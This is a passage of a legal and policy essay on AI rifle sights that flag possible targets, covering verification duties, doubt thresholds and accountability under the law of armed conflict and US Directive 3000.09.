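The article protects anyone the soldier recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as out of the fight, so it matters what the soldier could have seen. The long object may be a pole with a white cloth tied to it, and in a thermal image a white cloth can look just like a dark one at the same temperature. If the soldier could have seen the cloth by switching to an ordinary scope, its absence from the thermal image is a poor excuse for shooting.

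The object might also be a crutch. A limp doesn't protect a fighter who is still fighting, but it is a reason to check whether the person can fight at all. Article 41 applies even if the soldier is certain the person is an enemy, so the soldier would need to check this even with a flag that identified enemies perfectly.

### Which checks are feasible

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians, are not specially protected and are lawful to attack. When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that such duties could realistically fall only on senior commanders. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that state practice has since moved away from that view. The British military manual extends the duty to "single soldiers opening fire on their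 own initiative", if they have some discretion in how they carry out the attack. The soldier at dusk clearly has that discretion, since the decision to fire is the soldier's alone.

Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding the person's legal status, and confirming that the person about to be shot is the one who was assessed. He is writing about weapons that select targets by themselves. With a rifle sight that only suggests targets, the soldier remains responsible for every step.

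To gather information, the soldier can look through a magnifying scope, ask a comrade with binoculars, and call the platoon leader to find out who should be in the area. Judging reliability includes knowing what the box means and how well the sight works at this distance and in this light. The soldier has to decide the status of this particular person. Sari stresses that verifying a category is not enough, so a report that fighters often cross the field at dusk does not verify that the figure crossing it now is a fighter.

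The last step fails if the tracker has switched the box to somebody else behind a wall, because everything the soldier has learned then concerns the wrong person. The Norwegian manual, which Sari cites, requires soldiers to re-identify a person after losing sight of them.

Britain's declaration on joining the Protocol defined "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilian lives that a check might save against its military disadvantages, including delay and danger to the soldier's own side. He adds that such disadvantages do not excuse breaking an absolute rule, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians.

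A check is worth more when errors are common. Wolf observes that halving the error rate of a system that is wrong about two people in ten does far more good than halving the rate of a system that is wrong about one in a hundred. Most people whom an ordinary sight flags on a populated street are not enemies, so checking them has a very large benefit. In this case it also has almost no downside, because nobody is in immediate danger. Walking 150 metres across open ground for a better view, however, could get the soldier killed.

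Wolf says a person can check a machine's suggestion either by looking at the same data and asking whether the suggestion seems right, or by using information the machine did not have. A soldier does the first by looking closely at what is in the box and the second by calling the platoon leader.

States differ on what information counts when others later judge the decision. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, records Austria's understanding that a commander's decision should be judged on the information "actually" available. Britain's declaration refers to information "reasonably available". The difference could matter for a soldier who never made the radio call, because the platoon leader's knowledge was reasonably available but the soldier didn't actually have it. Even Austria's wording would not excuse the soldier, though, because Article 57 requires feasible checks.

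Even careful checking can fail when it relies on old information. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* discusses an attack on a school in Iran, which internal US investigations reportedly traced to outdated data that showed the site as a military base. The internal report attributed the mistake to human error, not technology. The article doubts that human error and technology can be separated so neatly, because AI systems affect how people process intelligence and make decisions. A related study, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argues from Israel's reported use of such systems that they can limit human involvement in legally significant decisions. Both deal with targeting by headquarters staff. A rifleman has the advantage of seeing the target directly, but a flag affects where the rifleman looks and for how long.

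A soldier who has made every feasible check and still cannot tell who the person is has complied with Article 57 but does not have permission to fire. Sari explains that the duty to verify is a duty to make an effort. Whether the soldier may then attack depends on how much doubt remains.

### Positive identification and the rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders on when soldiers may use force. They can be stricter than the law but not more permissive. Many require "positive identification" before a soldier fires.

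Elbit's 120-metre identification range refers only to how much detail a picture shows. In rules of engagement, identification means judging whether the target is lawful. Under the French manual Sari cites, positive identification provides "reasonable certainty" that a particular person or object in a particular place is a valid military objective. French forces make this identification when they analyse the target and again before they engage.

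US troops in Iraq carried a card that also used the phrase "reasonable certainty", while American policy for counterterrorism strikes has required "near certainty". Neither phrase comes with a percentage. Sari reports the view that these standards are best understood as policies for applying the law, not as proof that the law itself demands that much certainty. A soldier must still obey them. If the rules require positive identification and the soldier knows only that a person is carrying something long, the rules forbid the shot, however a court would interpret the Protocol.

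Commanders may also declare an armed group hostile, which lets soldiers fire on its members once they positively identify them. The soldier still has to determine whether the person in the box belongs to the group.

An order to treat everybody in an area as hostile can't settle that either. Sari cites the appeal judgment against Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general. The court rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and required attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants in each case.

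### How much doubt forbids the shot

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Read literally, this would forbid almost every attack on a person without a uniform, because some doubt nearly always remains. States and experts have therefore interpreted it in different ways.

| Source | Position on doubt | The figure at dusk |
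|---|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt requires more information | The soldier must keep checking |
| Britain | Presume a civilian if substantial doubt remains after assessing the information | Substantial doubt remains |
| Norway | The person must more likely than not be a lawful target | Nothing makes this more likely than not |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | The soldier is not certain of anything but a human shape |
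| United States | Presume a civilian unless the available information indicates a lawful target | No information does so |

The American position changed in July 2023. The 2015 edition of the Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Under the revised edition, which Sari still cites in 2026, decision-makers "must presume" protection unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. They must evaluate that information in good faith, and being a man of military age is not enough by itself to overcome the presumption.

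Under the revision, soldiers may attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith based on the available information, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. The Department of Defense presented the new text as a clearer statement of the rules that protect civilians.

Some military lawyers objected to the presumption. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, writing in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, quote the earlier edition's warning that fighters would exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians. A two-part critique in the same series cites the Army's 2022 legal handbook, which applied the same test of good faith, based on the available information, to every target. Schmitt supports the presumption but accepts that it could make soldiers hesitate, and hopes that training will prevent this. The disagreement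 does not affect the case of the figure at dusk, because a soldier who has no information about the person has no basis for a good-faith belief that the person is an enemy, with or without a presumption.

The deeper dispute is whether the law sets one level of certainty for every shot. Norway's "more likely than not" standard comes closest to a fixed probability. It is easy to state and treats every civilian alike. But a soldier can't calculate the probability without knowing how many of the people in the area are enemies, and a rule that is satisfied at 51% could allow 49 mistaken shots in every 100. Under the formula from the invented street example, a 50% threshold makes sense only if shooting a civilian is no worse than letting an enemy go. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 91%.

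Schmitt argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm. The attacker should also discount the target's value by the chance that the identification is wrong, that the shot will miss, or that a hit will not achieve its purpose. Under the Red Cross guidance, the required certainty likewise depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm an error could cause to the soldiers' own side or to civilians.

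This approach sets a strict standard for firing at dusk, because the figure is at most one rifleman who is threatening nobody, and the soldier can keep watching. If letting a rifleman go for now is a fiftieth as bad as killing a civilian, the soldier should be 98% sure the figure is a rifleman before firing.

At the other extreme, varying the standard becomes troubling. Suppose the long object might be a missile launcher, and failing to stop an attack on an airliner would be five times as bad as killing an innocent person. The formula would then permit the shot at a probability of 17%, although five out of six people shot at that probability would be civilians. Schmitt does not defend any such number. In 2016, he and two other lawyers, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status wherever most of the evidence points that way. Such a rule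 would set a minimum level of certainty, and the level required could still rise with the stakes. It would block the 17% shot, and it fits the words of Article 50(1) better than a standard with no minimum.

The usual test in courts and expert manuals is what a reasonable attacker would have believed. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, a UN tribunal held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe", in the attacker's circumstances and with the attacker's information, that the person is a combatant. This test suits decisions that soldiers make in seconds and avoids false precision, but it gives them little guidance in advance, and two reasonable soldiers may disagree.

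The test does help with one mistake that these sights can cause. A soldier may honestly believe that the box means "enemy", but that belief is unreasonable if the soldier was taught that the sight flags everyone. If the soldier was taught that the sight identifies the enemy, the mistake is easier to understand, and the people who wrote the training come under scrutiny.

Schmitt's varying standard is best read as describing what a reasonable soldier should weigh. The US Manual combines the two ideas similarly, listing the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. Sari also considers it a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. This reading has the better support. It means that the law does not set a number for how much worse a wrong shot is than a missed enemy, but requires the soldier to take the difference seriously.

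### Four changes to the case

**Somebody fires from the same spot.** A person who shoots at soldiers in support of the armed group is taking a direct part in hostilities, so it no longer matters whether that person is a member. The soldier also has less time, and fewer checks are feasible. But the soldier may still not know who fired. If the shot came from behind a wall where four people are sheltering, the sight may draw a box around all four, and each has on average a one in four chance of being the shooter. A flash from the long object, or a second soldier's report that this person fired, would be much stronger evidence than the box.

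The soldier must also consider the other three. Article 51(5)(b) treats an attack as indiscriminate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage. Sari notes that this comparison applies only after the soldier has verified a lawful target. It cannot justify aiming at someone who may well be a civilian and calling the death incidental.

**A friendly patrol is nearby.** The rules on doubt protect civilians, so the soldier's comrades have to rely mainly on the rules of engagement and positive identification. The patrol's presence makes it more likely that the long object is a friendly soldier's rifle, and makes a radio call more urgent and more useful. The soldier learns little from an "unknown" transponder result, because a patrol member's device may have failed. The figure could instead be a threat to the patrol, which would leave less time for checking.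 But until the soldier sees some sign of that threat, the patrol's presence is a reason to hold fire.

**The figure runs away.** Running does not protect an enemy fighter, because retreating is not surrendering. Nor does it make a civilian a lawful target, and civilians have good reason to run from armed men. Under the Red Cross guidance, a civilian's return from an attack is part of the same act, so a civilian who has just taken part in one may not regain protection as soon as they run. The soldier would need to know about the attack to apply this rule. Running reveals almost nothing about the status of an unidentified person, and under law enforcement rules it would never justify killing by itself.

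If a person appears to be aiming at the platoon but the software has not drawn a box around them, the missing box has no legal effect. The presumption of civilian status and the duty to verify apply regardless of what the software detects, and the soldier should judge by what the person is doing. It may be hard to tell a weapon from, say, a camera on a tripod when the object points straight at the soldier and only its end is visible.

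### What self-defence changes

Self-defence depends on what a person is doing, so the soldier may not need to know who the person is. The rules of US forces and many others let soldiers respond to a hostile act, or to clear signs that one is imminent, with no more force than the threat requires. Raising a rifle towards the platoon is such a sign. In the original case, the person is only carrying something and the box doesn't show what they are about to do, so the soldier has no ground for self-defence.

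In an armed conflict, the rules on distinction also apply to defensive shots. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". This usually makes no practical difference when soldiers return fire, because an enemy who is shooting at them is a lawful target anyway, but it matters for everyone else in view. A soldier under fire from one window may not shoot at a flagged figure in another just because the sight has put boxes around both people.

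Self-defence matters most as a justification when the danger comes from someone who is not part of the conflict. Suppose a householder mistakes the patrol for burglars and opens fire. He isn't supporting either side, so under the Red Cross guidance he is not taking a direct part in hostilities and remains a civilian. The soldiers may still fire back if they have no other way to protect their lives. Once he drops the gun and the danger has passed, self-defence no longer justifies shooting him, even if the sight still draws a box around him.

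Britain's declaration on Article 50 says that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. But it limits this to action "in conformity with other provisions of the Protocol", which include the ban on attacking civilians and the duty to verify. The declaration is more convincing as a reason to accept less certainty when there are signs of an attack than as permission to shoot an unidentified person with a long object near the platoon when the only sign of a threat is the box around them.

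## Who is responsible for a wrong shot, and what must be settled before the sight is issued

Suppose the figure who came out of the doorway at dusk was a resident carrying a pipe. The soldier's sight flags only people who seem to be armed, which the sights now on sale do not appear to do. It flagged the resident, and the soldier shot him.

Other people's choices led to that shot. The maker knew that the sight mistook tools for rifles more often at dusk, but gave the army one accuracy figure for all conditions. The procurement office accepted the maker's threshold. A lawyer had reviewed the sight only for use against drones, but the commander let soldiers use it against people. The trainer had never shown the soldiers a wrong flag.

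| Person | What they can know | What they owe beforehand | Ways to hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Training pictures, error rates, changes in each update | Honest figures and warnings about known faults | Contract penalties, lawsuits, fraud charges |
| Weapons reviewer | Planned uses and test results | A legal opinion that covers those uses | Professional discipline |
| Procurement office | What it asked for, tested and accepted | Realistic tests, a justified threshold, a way to record flags | Audits and parliamentary inquiries |
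| Commander | Where the unit will use the sight, and who lives there | Limits on use, and action after mistakes | Discipline, or prosecution for unlawful orders and for tolerating crimes |
| Trainer | How each soldier responds to wrong flags | Practice with wrong flags | Discipline for neglect of duty |
| Shooter | The scene, the radio traffic, the training | Every feasible check | Discipline or prosecution |

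The shooter was the only one who saw the man, but knew the least about the software and probably faces the heaviest penalty. A fair inquiry therefore has to examine what the others did months earlier.

### What the maker tells the army

An army that gets no help from the maker must run a long series of tests to learn a sight's error rates. Greg Jamieson, whose Toronto laboratory studied soldiers' use of flags, told Motherboard that people did not want to tell his team how reliable such technology was, because this was "sensitive information".

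Some secrecy about a sight's failures is reasonable, since an enemy who knew that it missed people behind rubble could exploit that. This justifies keeping the figures from the public but not from the army, which can classify the exact numbers and still teach soldiers that the sight often mistakes tools for rifles at dusk.

Suing the maker after a wrong shot is difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. A maker could lose this protection by hiding its dusk results, whereas reporting them would pass much of the responsibility to the buyer. The resident's family would also have to overcome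 US courts' reluctance to judge decisions made in combat.

### What a legal review should ask

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, similarly requires the armed services to ensure that lawyers review the purchase or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

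A reviewer learns more by asking in which circumstances soldiers who use the sight as trained would be likely to shoot civilians than by asking only whether the sight is illegal in itself. The reviewer will quickly answer no to the narrower question, because a soldier can aim the sight at a lawful target. The broader question requires test results for soldiers using the sight at the distances and in the light where the army plans to use it, not only the software's own error rates.

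SMASH controls when the rifle fires, and even a plain box affects where the soldier aims. Both are good reasons to review the rifle and sight together, even if a maker objects that a sight is an accessory and not a weapon.

A review of a sight bought to shoot down drones may be quick and narrow. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo under which lawyers should review a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), so reviewers should use that version.

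Ten days may be enough to review a weapon that soldiers use against drones. Using it against people needs a separate review, even if a soldier can switch the sight to ground targets in a moment.

The memo also requires anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system to sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If approvals need no explanation, officials have a reason to approve, much as a soldier who expects blame for ignoring a flag has a reason to follow it.

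### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 doesn't define "new". The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review. Directive 3000.09 likewise requires legal reviews of modifications, and further testing when software changes after the first operational tests.

The maker should not be able to change the sight without telling anyone. In June 2026, the presidential memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* ordered national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

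A retrained network is the hardest case, because the sight looks the same but makes different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 200 unarmed residents are carrying long tools. The old software wrongly flags 2 of those 20 and 8 of the other 180, for a false alarm rate of 5%. The new software flags 5 of the 20 but only 1 of the 180, for a rate of 3%. The update lowers the overall false alarm rate but raises the rate for people carrying tools from 10% to 25%.

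These are reasonable answers for some possible changes:

| Change | New tests | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Longer battery life, same detector | A short check that flags are unchanged | No |
| Network retrained on new pictures | Yes, with separate results for people carrying tools | If the errors affect where soldiers can lawfully use the sight |
| Lower threshold | Yes | If the earlier review relied on the old false alarm rate |
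| Red boxes for people who seem armed | Yes, with soldiers | Yes |
| Ground targets added to a drone sight | Yes, with soldiers | Yes |
| Sight fires at any flagged person who crosses the aiming point | Yes | Yes, and senior approval in the United States |

### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers a rifle sight

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The semi-autonomous definition includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" and for "timing of when to fire". SMASH does both, so a rifle fitted with it is a semi-autonomous weapon as long as the soldier chooses each target.

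The directive's exclusion of "unguided munitions" is better read as covering an ordinary bullet but not a sight that finds targets and times the shot. A maker could argue that the whole rifle is exempt because its bullets are unguided, but then the directive would list those functions and exempt many of the weapons that have them. Even if that argument held for ordinary bullets, it would fail for the "self-aiming" rounds that, according to Military Times, the Defense Innovation Unit has requested for small arms.

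Most autonomous weapons need special approval from three senior officials, but a semi-autonomous sight does not. Before formal development and again before fielding, the Pentagon must still document that the sight is semi-autonomous. The services must test it in realistic conditions, make its display easy for trained soldiers to understand, and certify that soldiers have learned what it can do. They must also monitor whether changes in the sight or its surroundings require more tests.

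If a later version let a soldier hold the trigger and sweep the rifle along a street while the sight fired at the first person who seemed armed, the sight would be autonomous. The soldier would have chosen only a general class of people, which the directive does not count as selecting a target. Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless they are exempt, and none of the exemptions covers shooting at people, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval in urgent cases.

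The directive may not cover goggles that flag people. It applies only to weapon systems, and the Pentagon could treat the goggles as information equipment, even if the soldier wearing them carries an ordinary rifle. The soldier would see the same box as in the sight and might make the same mistake. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the goggles under the same rules as the sight.

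The rules may soon change, because the June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending and called for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

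Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine covers how the military as a whole picks targets, not how one soldier aims, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### What the UN talks decided in 2026

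The UN talks were about weapons that choose their own targets, so they produced no rule for sights that leave a soldier to choose the target and fire. But their definition of those weapons shows how a sight could come under future rules.

The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling Text* (2025), from the CCW group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human intervening in those tasks. That description excludes a sight like SMASH but would probably include the sweeping sight. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people set only a class of targets and the system selects which members of the class to engage.

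The group agreed on a final text in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding and that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment to comply with international law. But the experts removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These qualities matter just as much for a sight when a human pulls the trigger, because a soldier needs to know how reliable a flag is and an investigator needs to trace what caused it.

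In November the weapons convention's member countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. National rules and the ordinary law of armed conflict would still govern today's sights under such a ban.

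### Who sets the threshold and the permitted uses

Directive 3000.09 assigns a senior official to oversee minimum levels of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. It doesn't specify who chooses the confidence score at which a sight shows a flag.

The maker is a poor choice to set the threshold for flagging a target. At a sales demonstration, everybody notices when the sight fails to flag a target, but people may not count the boxes it draws on bystanders, so the maker has a reason to set the threshold low. The maker also doesn't know how many enemies there will be where a unit patrols. A frightened soldier may also set the threshold too low, as Monfort and colleagues warned.

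The armed service should choose the sight's settings, because it can test the sight with soldiers and will have to answer for the results. It could approve one setting for a trench line and another for a town, publish the error rates for both in the manual, and let the commander decide which applies. The service should also record why it chose each setting. If it accepted more false flags to avoid missing enemies, an investigator should be able to find out who decided this and on what evidence.

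The commander decides whether soldiers may use the sight against people. Directive 3000.09 requires the top US regional commanders to use such weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and training. Aiming the sight at a man in a street does not meet that standard if testing and training covered only drones. A unit that receives SMASH for air defence needs written instructions, before its first patrol, on whether soldiers may use it against ground targets. Otherwise soldiers will decide for themselves when they find the setting for ground targets.

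The Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample may not have included a rifle sight.

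The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten positions. UA.News' *GAO* reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its plan for responsible AI. A buyer of sights should therefore get the name of whoever will monitor them after issue.

### Training with wrong flags

The Patriot crew's training had neglected false alarms, and Directive 3000.09 would not clearly prevent the same neglect with a rifle sight. The directive requires training to cover a weapon's limitations under realistic conditions, but it doesn't mention wrong flags. If a sight draws a box around every human shape, realistic training on a populated street would put most of the boxes on people soldiers shouldn't shoot. The training would also include enemies the sight has not boxed and bystanders standing next to flagged enemies.

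Testing a soldier takes more than a few wrong flags. Someone who would fire at one wrongly flagged figure in five has a 33% chance of making no mistakes on five such figures, and about a 1% chance on 20. The figures should appear in poor light and for only a few seconds, because a soldier who rejects a wrong flag after a long look at noon may still follow one at dusk.

The trainer needs the authority to withhold the sight from soldiers who keep shooting at wrongly flagged figures. The trainer should also record the results, including those of soldiers who passed. If a soldier shot the man with the pipe through a mistake that half the platoon had made on the range, the commander has more to explain than the shooter.

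### A record of what the sight displayed

After a wrong shot, the soldier may remember a red box while the maker insists that the sight drew a yellow one. Without a recording, an investigator can't tell who is right, whether the flag appeared before the soldier chose the target, or whether the tracker had moved the flag from one person to another.

A useful record would contain the camera image and everything the software drew on it, with the scores, threshold and software version. It would also show when the soldier locked the target and pulled the trigger. The video would need little storage. At 5 megabits a second, 30 seconds take up about 19 megabytes, so a thousand clips would fit in 19 gigabytes.

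Directive 3000.09 provides for collecting data after fielding, and the Pentagon's AI principles call for "auditable" methods and documentation. Neither specifically requires a recording of each shot, so an army that wants one has to put it in the contract.

Soldiers may dislike being filmed, and an enemy who captured a rifle might learn where its owner had been. Encryption and strict rules on access would reduce both problems. The recording can also protect the shooter, for example by proving that the display coloured a resident red. But it won't show what the soldier heard on the radio or glimpsed outside the frame, so an investigator who relies on it alone may judge the soldier unfairly.

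### When a mistaken shot is a crime

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime. A soldier who honestly believed the resident was an enemy did not intend to attack a civilian. Under Article 32 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, although a court is less likely to believe an absurd one was honest.

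The tribunal that convicted Stanislav Galić used a broader test. It held that a "wilful" attack on civilians can include a reckless one, but not a merely negligent one. National law can punish negligence as well. A US court-martial, for example, can convict a soldier of negligent homicide for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Prosecutions for mistakes in combat are rare, but the differences matter for the man with the pipe:

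| What the soldier did | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Knew he was a resident and shot him | A war crime, whatever the sight displayed |
| Realised he might well be a resident and fired without caring | A war crime under the Galić approach, and a serious offence in many national systems |
| Thought the flag meant "enemy", although training had explained that it did not | Usually no war crime, but possibly negligent homicide or a disciplinary offence |
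| Made the feasible checks, then saw him raise the pipe like a rifle | An honest and reasonable mistake, and no crime |

Following a flag makes a mistaken shot more reasonable only to the extent that the flag was good evidence. On the invented street, where most flagged people are not enemies, a soldier who says only "the sight flagged him" has given a reason to look again but not to shoot. The same explanation is much stronger where half the people in view are enemies. If an instructor had told soldiers that flags were right 98% of the time, that would also strengthen the shooter's defence and weaken the army's.

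Ignoring a correct flag could count against a soldier in some cases. If a transponder marks someone as a friend and the soldier shoots anyway, it would be very hard to call the mistake reasonable. Even if the sight only draws a plain box around a person behind a curtain, a soldier who fires into the room can't easily claim to have thought it was empty.

Suppose the sight correctly flags a fighter, but the soldier takes him for a resident and holds fire, and the fighter then kills someone. If the soldier held fire because he had real doubt, he followed the law, because the presumption of civilian status applies in cases of doubt. A soldier can commit a military offence by refusing a lawful order to fire or abandoning a duty to protect others. But the flag by itself is not an order, and an investigator should judge the decision by what the soldier knew before anyone learned that the flag was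 correct.

### What commanders and states answer for

A commander who orders soldiers to shoot everyone the sight flags is responsible for that order. Command responsibility is a separate rule for commanders who fail to act. Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to stop or punish those crimes.

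This rule applies only when subordinates commit crimes. If the soldier who shot the man with the pipe made an honest mistake and committed no crime, the commander cannot be guilty under the rule, even if the commander issued an untested sight. The army would have to rely on its own discipline for neglect of duty.

After the first wrong shots, a commander who receives reports that soldiers are firing at flagged residents without checking is on notice that some may be acting recklessly. A commander who then does nothing could be responsible for later crimes. At the least, the commander should stop soldiers from using the sight against people until someone finds out why the wrong shots happened.

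States can be responsible even when nobody goes to prison. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a warring party is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where appropriate. A soldier's reasonable mistake may not violate the law. But if the army knew that the sight flagged tools as rifles at dusk and never told its soldiers, the state may have failed in its own duty to take feasible precautions. The resident's family would usually have to rely on their government to pursue the claim, or on a voluntary payment made without admitting fault.

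### Whether an imperfect aid can reduce wrongful killing

Jamieson argues that a sight "doesn't have to be perfect" to help, because the alternative is a frightened soldier with a poor view, who also makes mistakes. His conditions, according to Motherboard, are that a human still pulls the trigger and understands the technology's pitfalls. He would rather work on explaining an aid's reliability to soldiers than on trying to make it flawless.

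Kogler's live-fire test supports the general idea, since even his imperfect aid more than halved the number of friends fired at. But a smart sight also makes soldiers more accurate, so fewer wrong decisions do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If the sight quadruples the chance of a hit, mistaken shots must fall by more than three-quarters before fewer people are wrongly hit. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because a soldier who misses may fire again and stray bullets can hit others.

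Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can be blamed for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns instead of an "erosion of accountability" when machines select and attack targets. Elish's warning fits a human-triggered sight better, because there is always someone to blame.

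Armies say they require human judgment. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares official wordings, including "appropriate human oversight" in Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO. These phrases don't help a commander decide whether a soldier with two seconds to act is exercising judgment, but a test in realistic conditions could. Soldiers who reject most wrong flags and can explain why are exercising judgment. If they follow nearly all the wrong flags, the army has left them to do little more than pull the trigger and should not hold them solely responsible.

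**Loss of skill.** Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators lose skills they no longer practise, but still have to take over when the machine fails. Dakota Wood raised a similar concern about the Army's aiming system. Soldiers using a sight that flags people might first lose the habit of searching a street themselves. Regular practice with the flags turned off is a good remedy if commanders set aside time for it. None of the experiments on flags followed soldiers long enough to measure the loss.

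The sociologist Martin Shaw argued in *The New Western Way of War* (2005) that Western armies protect their own soldiers by fighting in ways that shift risk to civilians. A flag could have this effect if it lets soldiers shoot sooner and from farther away, where they can't see who they are shooting. It could also reduce the risk to civilians, because a soldier who finds a possible threat earlier has more time to identify it. The effect depends on whether soldiers use the saved time to check again or to shoot sooner, which commanders decide when they write the rules for using the sight.

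Jamieson's argument therefore depends on conditions that an army has to create. Soldiers can't understand a sight's pitfalls if the maker won't disclose them and no trainer has shown the soldiers a wrong flag. Without that disclosure and training, the sight would improve a soldier's aim but wouldn't help the soldier judge whom to shoot.
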